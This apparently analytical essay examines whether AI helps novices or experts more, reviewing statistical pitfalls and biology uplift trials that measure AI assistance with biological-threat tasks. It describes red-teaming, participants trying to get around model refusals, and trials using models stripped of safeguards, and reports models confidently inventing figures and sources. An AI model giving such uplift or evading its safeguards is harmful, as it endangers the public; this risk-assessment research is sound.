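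Long projects favour experts if nobody can retry a step. With ten knowledge steps, the expert gains 8.7 points and the cabinetmaker 1.0, because even with a 70% chance of success on each step, ten successes in a row are unlikely.

AI could also help indirectly with the steps it can't do. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) assume that workers have a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, they can spend longer on the rest. If the novice used the saved time to practise and got each hands-on step right 20% of the time, the completion rate with AI would quadruple to 1.4%.

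The order of the steps may matter too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models firms in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain, so its benefits depend on how the steps it can do are grouped. The model concerns costs, but grouping could also affect whether a project succeeds. If a person has to carve between decisions, they must describe the half-finished violin to the AI each time, and a novice may describe it badly.

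Finally, the pattern can reverse as AI improves. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model workers who either do a task themselves or delegate it to a machine. Whether better technology helps low- or high-skill workers more depends on how skilled they are compared with the machine, and on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. In many of the paper's cases, inequality falls and then rises as the technology improves.

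The violin example shows this pattern if people hand a knowledge step to the AI whenever it is better at that step than they are. As the AI's accuracy rises to 80%, only the novice and the cabinetmaker benefit, and the gap between the novice's and the expert's completion rates shrinks slightly, from 18.4 points to 17.9. Above 80%, the expert benefits too. With a perfect AI, the expert finishes 36% of the time and the novice 1%, a gap of 35 points. An experiment could therefore find that one model narrows the gap shortly before the next model widens it.

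### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A *ceiling effect* occurs when a test can't register improvement among people who already score near the maximum. Suppose AI improves everyone's work by the equivalent of 20 points, but the test stops at 100. A novice goes from 30 to 50, but an expert who starts at 92 can gain only 8 points, so AI seems to help the novice more even though it helped both equally. A *floor effect* occurs when a test is so hard that the novice scores zero with and without AI, while the expert goes from 30 to 50. AI therefore tends to look as if it narrows the skill gap on easy tests and widens it on hard ones.

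Sometimes a test's maximum score reflects a real limit in the work. For example, once a support agent has solved a customer's problem, there may be nothing useful left to add. Researchers need to ask whether ability above the maximum would matter outside the test. An expert who already gets full marks for a written plan might use AI to work faster or attempt something harder, and the marks wouldn't show it.

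*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends checking for ceiling and floor effects in a pilot study. The best remedy is probably to include tasks of varying difficulty, though this helps only if some people at each skill level succeed. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises in RAND's hacking trial, so the results on those exercises can't show which group gained more in completed attacks.

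Results are easier to trust when one group gains and the other loses. If AI lowers novices' average and raises experts', the gap widens whether researchers measure it as a ratio or a difference. If both groups gain, which one gains more can depend on the measure they choose.

### Luck in the measure of skill

Regression to the mean made weaker radiologists appear to gain most from AI in one of the analyses by Yu and colleagues. The distortion is larger when scores on the two tests are less closely correlated. If the correlation is 0.6 and scores are equally spread out on both tests, people who score 10 points below average on the first will typically score about 6 below average on the second.

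Suppose a company tests its staff, gives everyone AI and tests them again. The AI helps everyone equally, by 5 points. All scores here are relative to the average without AI:

| | First test | Second test without AI | Second test with AI | Gain since first test | Gain compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker staff | −10 | −6 | −1 | +9 | +5 |
| Stronger staff | +10 | +6 | +11 | +1 | +5 |

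In a before-and-after comparison, the weaker staff appear to gain nine times as much as the stronger staff. Subtracting a control group's results removes the drift and leaves a gain of 5 points for both weaker and stronger staff. This works only if researchers sort the AI group and the control group by the same measure of skill, taken before anyone gets AI.

The drift can be large in practice. The correlation of 0.41 in Noy and Zhang's control group means that someone who scored one standard deviation below average on the first writing task would typically have been 0.41 below on the second, without any help. Among people offered ChatGPT, the figure was 0.14. Weak writers with ChatGPT therefore closed 0.86 standard deviations of their shortfall, but about two-thirds of that would have happened anyway. (Luck isn't the only cause. Some people were probably just better at the second kind of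 document.)

Noisy skill measures put some people in the wrong category, a problem that a control group doesn't solve. Suppose AI helps true novices by 20 points and true experts by 4, but a quarter of the people in each category belong in the other one. The average gain will be 16 points among those labelled novices and 8 among those labelled experts, so the measured difference is 8 points when the real one is 16. In a randomised trial, this kind of noise usually makes differences between groups look smaller than they are.

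### How many people the comparison needs

Measuring the difference between two groups' gains as precisely as the average gain takes four times as many people. The difference is often smaller than the average gain, and detecting it as reliably then takes even more people. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains the arithmetic.

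Suppose half the participants are novices and half are experts, and half of each group get AI. AI raises scores by 0.4 standard deviations on average. A trial needs 196 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that average effect at the usual level of statistical significance. The number needed to detect a difference between the groups depends on how large it is:

| Novices' gain | Experts' gain | Difference | People needed |
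| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3,136 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 784 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 196 |

In the first row, a trial with 196 people would have about a 10% chance of detecting the difference. If it did, the estimate would probably be far too large, because only an unusually large estimate reaches significance in a small trial. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates exaggerated the true difference by a factor of more than three on average. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, if a study needs 100 people to detect an effect, showing that the effect is 70% smaller in a second group can take 800.

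Most trials of AI are much smaller. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With that many, the two groups' gains would have to differ by about 1.1 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 153, the size of one of the laboratory trials in biology, they would have to differ by 0.9. In Cruces and colleagues' Argentine experiment on education, the gains differed by 0.41 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size reliably takes about 750 people, and the experiment had 1,174.

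*Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a stricter standard of evidence for new claims about AI, one that would give a false alarm once in 200 trials instead of once in 20. The stricter standard is reasonable when a result could influence whether a company releases a model, but it would raise all of these numbers by about 70%.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects this whole approach. Its researchers piloted a laboratory study with volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. They have a point about small studies, because watching ten people may reveal which step they fail at, which an average score doesn't show. But it can't establish that one group gains more than another. McCaslin and colleagues more modestly suggest that reports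 state what an uplift experiment is and isn't large enough to show.

### People missing from the sample

Even a very large trial can mislead if it includes only part of the range of skill, a problem called *range restriction*. Most of the workplace studies compared people within one occupation, and employers had already turned away anyone who couldn't do the job.

Suppose a violin workshop employs cabinetmakers and violin makers but would never hire the novice. If AI raised the cabinetmakers' completion rate by 12.1 points and the violin makers' by 7.8, researchers studying the staff would correctly report that the less-skilled workers gained more. But the novice gains only 0.3 points, whereas extending the pattern to people with even less skill would predict a gain of more than 12.1.

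Hiring can also change how skills are correlated. A violin workshop might hire a cabinetmaker who knows nothing about violins but has excellent manual skills, so staff who are weak in one skill are probably strong in another. Novices are often weak in all of them. Benzell and Myers' model implies that an AI that makes up for one missing skill could therefore affect the two groups quite differently.

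A narrow range of skill also makes differences harder to detect. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a statistics guide from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, notes that selecting people by skill reduces a study's power to find that skill matters. If the gain from AI changes steadily with skill, halving the range of skill halves the difference in gain between the most and least skilled people, and researchers need four times as many people to detect it.

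Even the Argentine experiment, which Lichtinger counts as a meaningful advance on studies of a single occupation, didn't set out to include trained specialists.

Trials that recruit only novices don't measure how much AI helps experts. Even if novices with one biology course gained no more from AI than those with none, skill could still matter. Both groups might be stuck at the same hands-on step, and AI might do more for someone who had already mastered it.

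## In biology tasks done on paper or computer, who gains most?

AI helps novices a great deal with hard biology questions, and it helps biologists with PhDs write better laboratory protocols. It isn't clear which group gains more, because researchers have rarely given both groups the same AI, task and amount of time. The one trial that measured the gain in both groups found a larger gain among experts, but the experts had a version of the model that was less likely to refuse requests.

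In all these trials, participants submit a written answer or a computer file, which graders compare with a marking scheme. Nobody has to carry out the procedure. Organisers also keep many of the tasks secret for safety reasons, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the marks reflect real ability.

### Experts and students with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat. The organisers chose unrelated tasks so that nobody would learn a complete process. Graders who didn't know which participants had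 used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10.

| | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness | Version of GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 | Research version that rarely refused |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 | Standard version |

The experts' accuracy rose three and a half times as much as the students', which would widen the gap between them, but neither group's gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. The difference between the two gains is even less certain. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a trial of 100 people is likely to detect such a difference only if the gains differ by at least about 1.1 standard deviations.

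A bigger problem is that the experts used a research version of GPT-4 and the students didn't. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', and some students spent a good deal of time trying to get around them. The research version also gave longer lists and more figures, and cited sources more readily, though some of them didn't exist. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their expertise, the better tool or both. OpenAI's own reason for not comparing the groups was that the students, whose median age was 25, were older and better educated than it had intended, so they didn't represent typical undergraduates.

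The marking scheme may also have favoured experts. If a participant missed an early step, graders gave no accuracy marks for the more advanced steps that depended on it. As in the violin example, good advice about a late step could raise the accuracy marks only of people who had got the early steps right. This is a reasonable way to mark a process that fails at the first mistake, but marking each step separately might have shown a smaller difference between experts and students.

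On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 were about as accurate as experts without it. So AI can bring less-skilled people up to the level of unaided experts, even in a trial where the experts' scores rise more.

RAND published a similar study at about the same time. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans between teams with a language model and teams with only the internet. The teams worked for much longer than OpenAI's participants and used models that refused some requests. Each plan came from a whole team, so we can't tell which members benefited. Both studies used models from 2023, so they provide little evidence about what current models can do.

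### Novices with newer models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a larger and more recent test (*in silico* means done on a computer). Its participants could use several leading models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The researchers counted people as novices if they had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They used eight sets of tasks and recruited two quite different groups:

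- Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six of the sets over two months. Each person alternated between working with AI and working without it.
- Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience worked on the other two sets, which involved long computer-based problems. Most did a single task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

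The programmers were new to biology but already had some of the skills their tasks required, so some of them were closer to partly skilled people than to novices. The two groups did different tasks, so we can't compare their gains.

Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an *odds ratio*. If $p$ is the chance of a right answer, the odds are

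$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or 18% accuracy, which is close to the reported figure. So the novices became about three and a half times as accurate, a rise of 12 or 13 percentage points. If they had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, a larger rise of 31 points but only 1.6 times the starting accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to roughly 12% to 27% accuracy with AI.

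Even with AI, the novices got more than four in five answers wrong. But the questions were hard, and several of the tests required people to pick every correct statement from a list of up to ten, so someone who chose nearly all of them could still get no credit.

The comparison with experts received most of the attention. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about working with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts still scored higher on molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with AI.

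These comparisons favor the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Extra time did little for the novices without AI, whose scores stayed largely flat as they worked. It might have helped experts more, since they know where to look and can understand what they find.

The study also didn't measure how much AI would have helped the experts. The novices gained 22.6 points on the virology test. Experts with AI would have had to score about 45% to gain as much, and nobody knows whether they would have.

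Newer models give some reason to expect novices to keep gaining more than experts on this kind of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the developer's tests of the model, reports that the model alone scored 57.4% on a version of the virology test. If everyone copied its answers, novices would gain 52 percentage points and experts 35. To match the novices' gain, experts would have to score about 75% by catching many of the model's mistakes.

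### When the important paper is already on the desk

AI made no clear difference on one of the long virology problems. The group without it scored 58.2% and the group with it 53.4%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject before they started. They think this made the task more about understanding the paper than finding the right knowledge, so AI had less to add.

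If they are right, much of the novices' gain on the other tests came from finding and selecting information. An expert would often know which paper to read and so would gain less from that kind of help. But the evidence is weak, because only about 15 people did this task and the organisers accidentally left one required part out of the instructions. On another task, neither group scored anything, so we can't learn from it who gains.

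Other studies of novices point in the same direction as the main result. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that novices with language models were more likely to write feasible laboratory protocols than novices with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also describes trials that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which novices using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 made notably better plans for acquiring a biological weapon. These results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4. But Anthropic said in early 2025 that its highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Earlier uplift trials sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants, too few for a precise estimate.

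### Why did models often do better alone?

On most of the eight task sets for which the researchers had the scores, the best model working alone outscored the novices it was supposed to help. These are the average scores they report for four of the sets:

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Practical biology research | 42.2% | 60.5% |
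| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Very hard general questions | 27.8% | 10.7% |

On the molecular biology test, novices with access to AI models scored only slightly more than half of what they would have scored by copying a typical model's answers.

About 83% of the novices tried to check what a model told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking may have led some of them to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In this study, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The choice of model may also explain part of the loss, because participants spread their questions over many models, some of them weaker than the ones the researchers tested alone.

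The last row of the table is only weak evidence that people can add something, because some participants found questions from that test posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on that test early to limit the effect.

The novices were also overconfident in their answers. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. A confident mistake matters more in a long project than on a test, because the person planning the project may base many later steps on it.

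In other trials, refusals hindered novices. Here, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The figure comes from what people wrote about their work, so it may miss some who met a refusal and didn't mention it, but it suggests that refusals did little to hold these novices back.

### Biologists with PhDs

Anthropic has run a series of trials with people who are far from novices. In one, biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in biological weapons or defence wrote a complete protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. Despite their training, these participants are a good example of partly skilled people, because they understood biology in general but lacked particular knowledge that the task needed.

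The marking scheme had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the whole procedure. People had 16 hours of working time.

| Help | People or runs | Average critical failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

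Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than six other biologists who had only the internet. (The people with Opus 4.5 were in an earlier trial, which had its own internet-only group of 11.) So someone with a PhD can still gain from AI, and these biologists, unlike the best support agents, still had a lot to learn.

The comparison between models is less reliable. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes on average than people with the older Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 was more capable in general. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to fit in their 16 hours and the later groups had three, which may have mattered. Each group also had only about ten people, so the difference could be due to chance, which could just as easily exaggerate a newer model's improvement.

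No one produced a complete protocol. The best still contained two critical failures, and all but two of the participants' protocols contained at least four. If every protocol had the same chance of failing at each of the 18 points, and the failures were independent, an average of 6.6 failures would mean that about 0.03% of protocols had none. An average of 4.3 would raise this to 0.7%. Before the trial, Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as a notable result, and an average of 1.8 would leave about 15% of protocols free of critical failures. These percentages are only illustrative, because real mistakes cluster in the weaker protocols, but they show how a modest fall in the average could eventually produce a large rise in the number of usable protocols.

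The same document can also help an expert more than a novice. An experienced virologist might notice two critical mistakes in a protocol and correct them, while a novice would probably follow it as written. Anthropic adds that even with a perfect protocol, a considerable gap would remain between writing the procedure and carrying it out, including for experts.

The model's solo runs contained slightly fewer critical failures than the protocols that biologists wrote with its help. Five solo runs are too few to show that the biologists made the protocols worse, but they suggest that a PhD added little to the average protocol with a model this capable. If so, a novice who let the model do the writing might have produced something similar. Anthropic didn't include novices in the trial, so we can't check this.

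### Misled biologists and the right question

AI doesn't always help people with advanced training. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked a small number of graduate-trained biologists to predict the consequences of a biological risk that was new to them. Those with a language model did slightly worse than those with only a web search, though the difference was not significant. False statements in the model's output misled some of them, who had years of training in biology but not in the area needed to spot the errors.

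The same model reasoned correctly when a scientist who already understood the risk guided it. Only the scientist could get the right answer out of the model, but had nothing to gain from it, having known it beforehand. Elicitation creates uplift only for people who know enough to ask the right question but not enough to answer it. People with a background in a neighbouring part of the subject are the most likely to be in that position.

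The study used a 2024 model, and newer models may need less guidance, but they still make this kind of mistake. In a second trial with Mythos Preview, ten PhD-level biologists each had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. In several cases, the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

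Specialists in virology and biological defence did better with the same model, and most reached a plan they judged to have only narrow gaps. This doesn't show that they gained more from the model. They graded their own plans, and they may already have been the most capable, since Anthropic says that specialists can work out credible plans without the model.

### Does AI help most where the user knows least?

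More than a dozen specialists *red teamed* Mythos Preview, meaning they tried to get dangerous help from it to find out how much it could give. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer). Nobody gave it a 4, and the median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields.

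Several of the specialists independently said that the model helped most where the user knew least. This resembles the finding that support agents gained most on the types of problem they saw least often. This kind of evidence compares a person with themselves, so differences in talent or motivation between people can't explain the pattern.

However, one specialist cautioned that people may get this impression because they find it harder to recognise errors outside their own field. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time in every subject. A virologist who catches all its mistakes about viruses but none about chemistry will think it is right 70% of the time in virology and always right in chemistry. The virologist may well gain more in chemistry, having more to learn there, but would feel just as helped if the advice were useless. Nobody checked the remark against a measured result. One evaluator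 did find that the model had suggested technical solutions that would have guaranteed failure, and someone from another field could easily have accepted them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model it released two months later, describes an exercise that tests the idea more directly. Anthropic recruited six biologists with PhDs and paired each with someone skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an imaginary disease. Independent experts marked the designs for scientific quality and feasibility.

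Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. Anthropic concluded that model access seemed to have cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge, and counted the exercise among its strongest evidence that the model was becoming dangerous.

The result is striking, but it comes from only six pairs. If specialists and generalists were equally good with AI, generalists would take both of the top places one time in five by luck. The result is therefore consistent with the two groups being equal, but it is no reason to think that generalists were better. Specialists may still have had a moderate advantage that happened not to show. We also do not know how large their advantage was to begin with, because no pair worked without AI. The exercise required new approaches, which may have made knowledge of the established ones less useful.

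The graders estimated that the designs would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. That is a large saving if the estimate is accurate, but it is a guess, because the study had no control group.

### Signs that expertise still matters

The chemistry results in the same document suggest the opposite. Anthropic found that the model provided more capability to users with more scientific expertise and more skill in elicitation. Specialists in chemical weapons defence rated the model's help at or near specialist level, while chemists with PhDs but without that background reported moderate help.

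Those ratings don't show that the specialists gained more, because a specialist who says the model gave specialist-level advice is rating the advice and may have known most of it already. The chemists without the specialist background did significantly better with the model than a comparison group with only the internet, but the comparison group had three people.

Anthropic's general experience is more informative, though it isn't an experiment. The company reports that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes substantial scientific expertise and skill with language models, and often several attempts. Performance fell quickly when users steered a model badly. The specialists who tested Mythos 5 also found that its protocols remained superficial until an expert refined them, and that it recovered poorly when someone pointed out its errors. Its wording was equally confident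 for figures it had looked up and figures it had invented, so the only way to tell them apart was to work them out again.

These findings are compatible with the success of the generalist microbiologists, who had PhDs and were each paired with someone who knew how to use the model. They lacked only specialist knowledge of plant disease, which the model could supply. A complete novice working alone would have lacked the scientific training and the skilled partner as well. On this reading, AI replaces specialised knowledge more easily than it replaces general scientific judgement, so people who already have that judgement benefit most on a long, open-ended task. The evidence is suggestive at best, since Anthropic didn't give novices the same exercise.

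### Which comparisons are missing?

Few trials have results for both skill levels, with and without AI.

| Trial | Less skilled, no AI | Less skilled, AI | More skilled, no AI | More skilled, AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Students | Students | Experts | Experts, with a different version |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Novices | Novices | Experts, with less time | None |
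| Anthropic, virology protocol | PhD-level biologists | PhD-level biologists | None | None |
| Anthropic, crop disease | None | General microbiologists | None | Plant disease specialists |

Only OpenAI's trial has a result in every column, and it gave the two groups different tools. Results from one trial can't fill the gaps in another, because they measure different things. For instance, the novices' gain on short questions is a rise of 12 points in accuracy, while the PhD-level biologists' gain on the virology protocol is a fall in the number of critical failures. Expressing both in standard deviations wouldn't make them comparable, because a standard deviation is larger in a varied group than in one whose members have similar training.

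The studies also differed in whether the models had safeguards. Anthropic's human trials mostly used versions without the usual safeguards, which answer dangerous questions more readily than the public versions. Those results are closer to what someone could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. The novices who answered short questions used models with safeguards on. If novices have more trouble than experts getting past safeguards, trials without safeguards will overstate how much novices gain relative to experts.

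The baseline is also becoming harder to define. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI was much weaker. In the study of short questions, the control group was told to avoid the AI summaries that now appear in ordinary web searches. Both choices make sense for measuring everything AI has added. But someone who wants to cause harm today already has last year's models, so a new model adds less danger than these trials suggest. The difference probably matters most for novices, who had the most to gain from the earlier models.

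Comparisons within a randomised trial are much safer. We can be fairly confident that AI improved novices' answers to short questions, and that Mythos Preview improved PhD-level biologists' protocols. These results suggest that people at both ends of the skill range benefit.

Researchers could fill one of the gaps with little new work, because the short-question tests and the experts' scores without AI already exist. They could give experts the same models and the same hour and a half that the novices had, and see whose accuracy rises more. Because each person answers many questions, the estimates would be less noisy than those from a single long task. The result might not apply to long plans, though, because a novice can copy the model's answer to a short question, but over 16 hours of planning somebody has to notice when one part of the plan contradicts another.

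## What changes when the work moves to the laboratory bench?

AI has helped novices much less at the laboratory bench than on paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, in which only 9 of 153 novices completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks. Those with AI did so no more often than those with only the internet. Many researchers think that *wet-lab tasks*, meaning hands-on work with biological materials, depend on skills that people can't learn from text, and the result seemed to support this view. But researchers from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio later reviewed the participants' notebooks and chats and found that many people with AI had used the wrong materials in one task, so their attempts would have failed regardless of their manual skill.

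Who benefits from AI depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't help them much, and people who already had the skill would gain more. If the main problem was bad advice, a more accurate chatbot could help novices a great deal.

### Know-how that is hard to write down

The idea of tacit knowledge in science comes mainly from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, explains his argument that scientists rely on explicit methods but also on know-how they absorb through practice and tradition. Riding a bicycle is a familiar example. Most cyclists can't say how they stay upright, and a beginner who memorises a correct explanation will still fall off.

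The sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge spreads between laboratories. In the 1970s he followed scientists trying to copy a new kind of laser and found that nobody succeeded from published descriptions alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one. Collins later divided tacit knowledge by why it is hard to pass on. Some stays unwritten only because experts don't realise a beginner lacks it. Some is physical skill, like a cyclist's balance, and some belongs to a group whose members learn it by working together.

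AI should help most with knowledge that people could write down but rarely do, since a model's training data may include the few places where somebody did. It should help least with skills that depend on balance and touch.

### Why weapons programmes struggled

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that since the 1980s people have expected one new technology after another to make biological weapons easy to produce, and have overrated written instructions each time. Her main example is a Soviet weapon designed in Russia for a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff had samples and extensive written procedures, but couldn't make the weapon until some of its designers came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the process to the local equipment and conditions took years of testing.

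Her argument also covers organisations. A team builds up knowledge that no member has alone, and loses much of it when the team splits up. Secret programmes are especially bad at building such knowledge, because precautions against detection also make it harder for people to learn from each other. Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of weapons programmes, has likewise argued that threat assessments pay too much attention to materials and published methods, and too little to the people and working arrangements needed to use them.

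Money and specialists don't guarantee success either. *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera's essay on AI and biological risk, describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. When its members sprayed what they believed was a biological weapon from a rooftop, nobody was harmed. Olvera thinks each step may have looked correct on paper, but that the team had no experience with those particular steps.

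The Soviet factory staff and some of the cult's members had relevant training, so they were at least partly skilled. If they failed with detailed instructions or expert colleagues, a novice with a chatbot seems to have little chance. These cases also cast doubt on the idea that partly skilled people need only one missing fact, because the staff and cult members mostly lacked practice, which a chatbot can't do for them.

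Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects AI to be more useful to experts than to novices. She argues that novices can't tell whether its advice is correct, while experts can interpret the advice and then test it in the laboratory. Experts' advantage in detecting errors can make AI widen the skill gap.

The historical evidence has limits. Making a weapon in a factory for an army is much harder than making a small amount of something once. The factory's staff also had fixed documents, whereas someone with a chatbot can describe what went wrong and ask for suggestions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the answers are still only words and may contain errors. That is true, but advice about the specific problem should be more useful than a manual written for another site.

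### Is lack of practice a reliable barrier?

Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio post from October 2026, object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from moving liquid with a pipette to the judgement of a leading scientist. They estimate how long a person would need to learn different parts of it:

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
| --- | --- |
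| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Their disagreement with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley depends largely on this claim. Her Soviet example concerns the skills that take longest to learn, so it matters less if an attacker doesn't need them. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, because describing the simplest route would be dangerous.

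Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are within reach, noting that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 and that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in engineering biology. But most of these people have teachers and colleagues to correct them. The figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but they are much weaker evidence about someone who has to learn it alone and in secret.

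Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey make a stronger claim in a 2025 paper for RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, they want researchers to stop presuming that biological weapons require tacit knowledge at all. They divide this knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that AI models can give useful guidance on them in words. They say the leading models of late 2024 could already provide meaningful help.

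Brent and McKelvey's main case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training but learned enough from the internet to build a bomb. He had to solve practical problems that his written sources didn't cover, and they consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. The case shows that a determined novice can learn difficult practical work alone. But it is a single example, which they chose because it succeeded, and it involved chemicals rather than living things. Breivik also worked without AI, so the case is evidence that some novices can already do more than people assume, but it doesn't show that AI would increase what they can do.

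Revill and Jefferson argue, more moderately, that advances in information and communications technology have partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. For example, a video can show how an experienced person holds an instrument, which a page of text can't. On this view, AI is the latest of several tools that have each removed part of the barrier.

### A trial with 153 novices

The research organisation Active Site ran Hong and colleagues' trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, but half came from biological fields, so many knew some biology but were new to lab work.

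All participants received four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to two groups. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Both groups could use the internet, but one had AI tools blocked, while the other had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

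Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work without help from other people. They could attempt each task as many times as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Together, the tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the organisers chose low-risk materials that were unrelated across tasks.

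| Task | Succeeded with internet only (76 people) | Succeeded with AI as well (77 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring liquids accurately | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Measuring genetic material | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |
| Core sequence: cells, DNA and virus | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

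Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the core sequence in advance as their main outcome. We can learn very little from the difference of one person, because the 95% confidence interval is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of what it would have been, or multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

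AI's clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the success rate was 14 percentage points higher with AI, just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers didn't adjust for having tested several tasks, so the apparent benefit could still be partly luck.

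### How large was the help?

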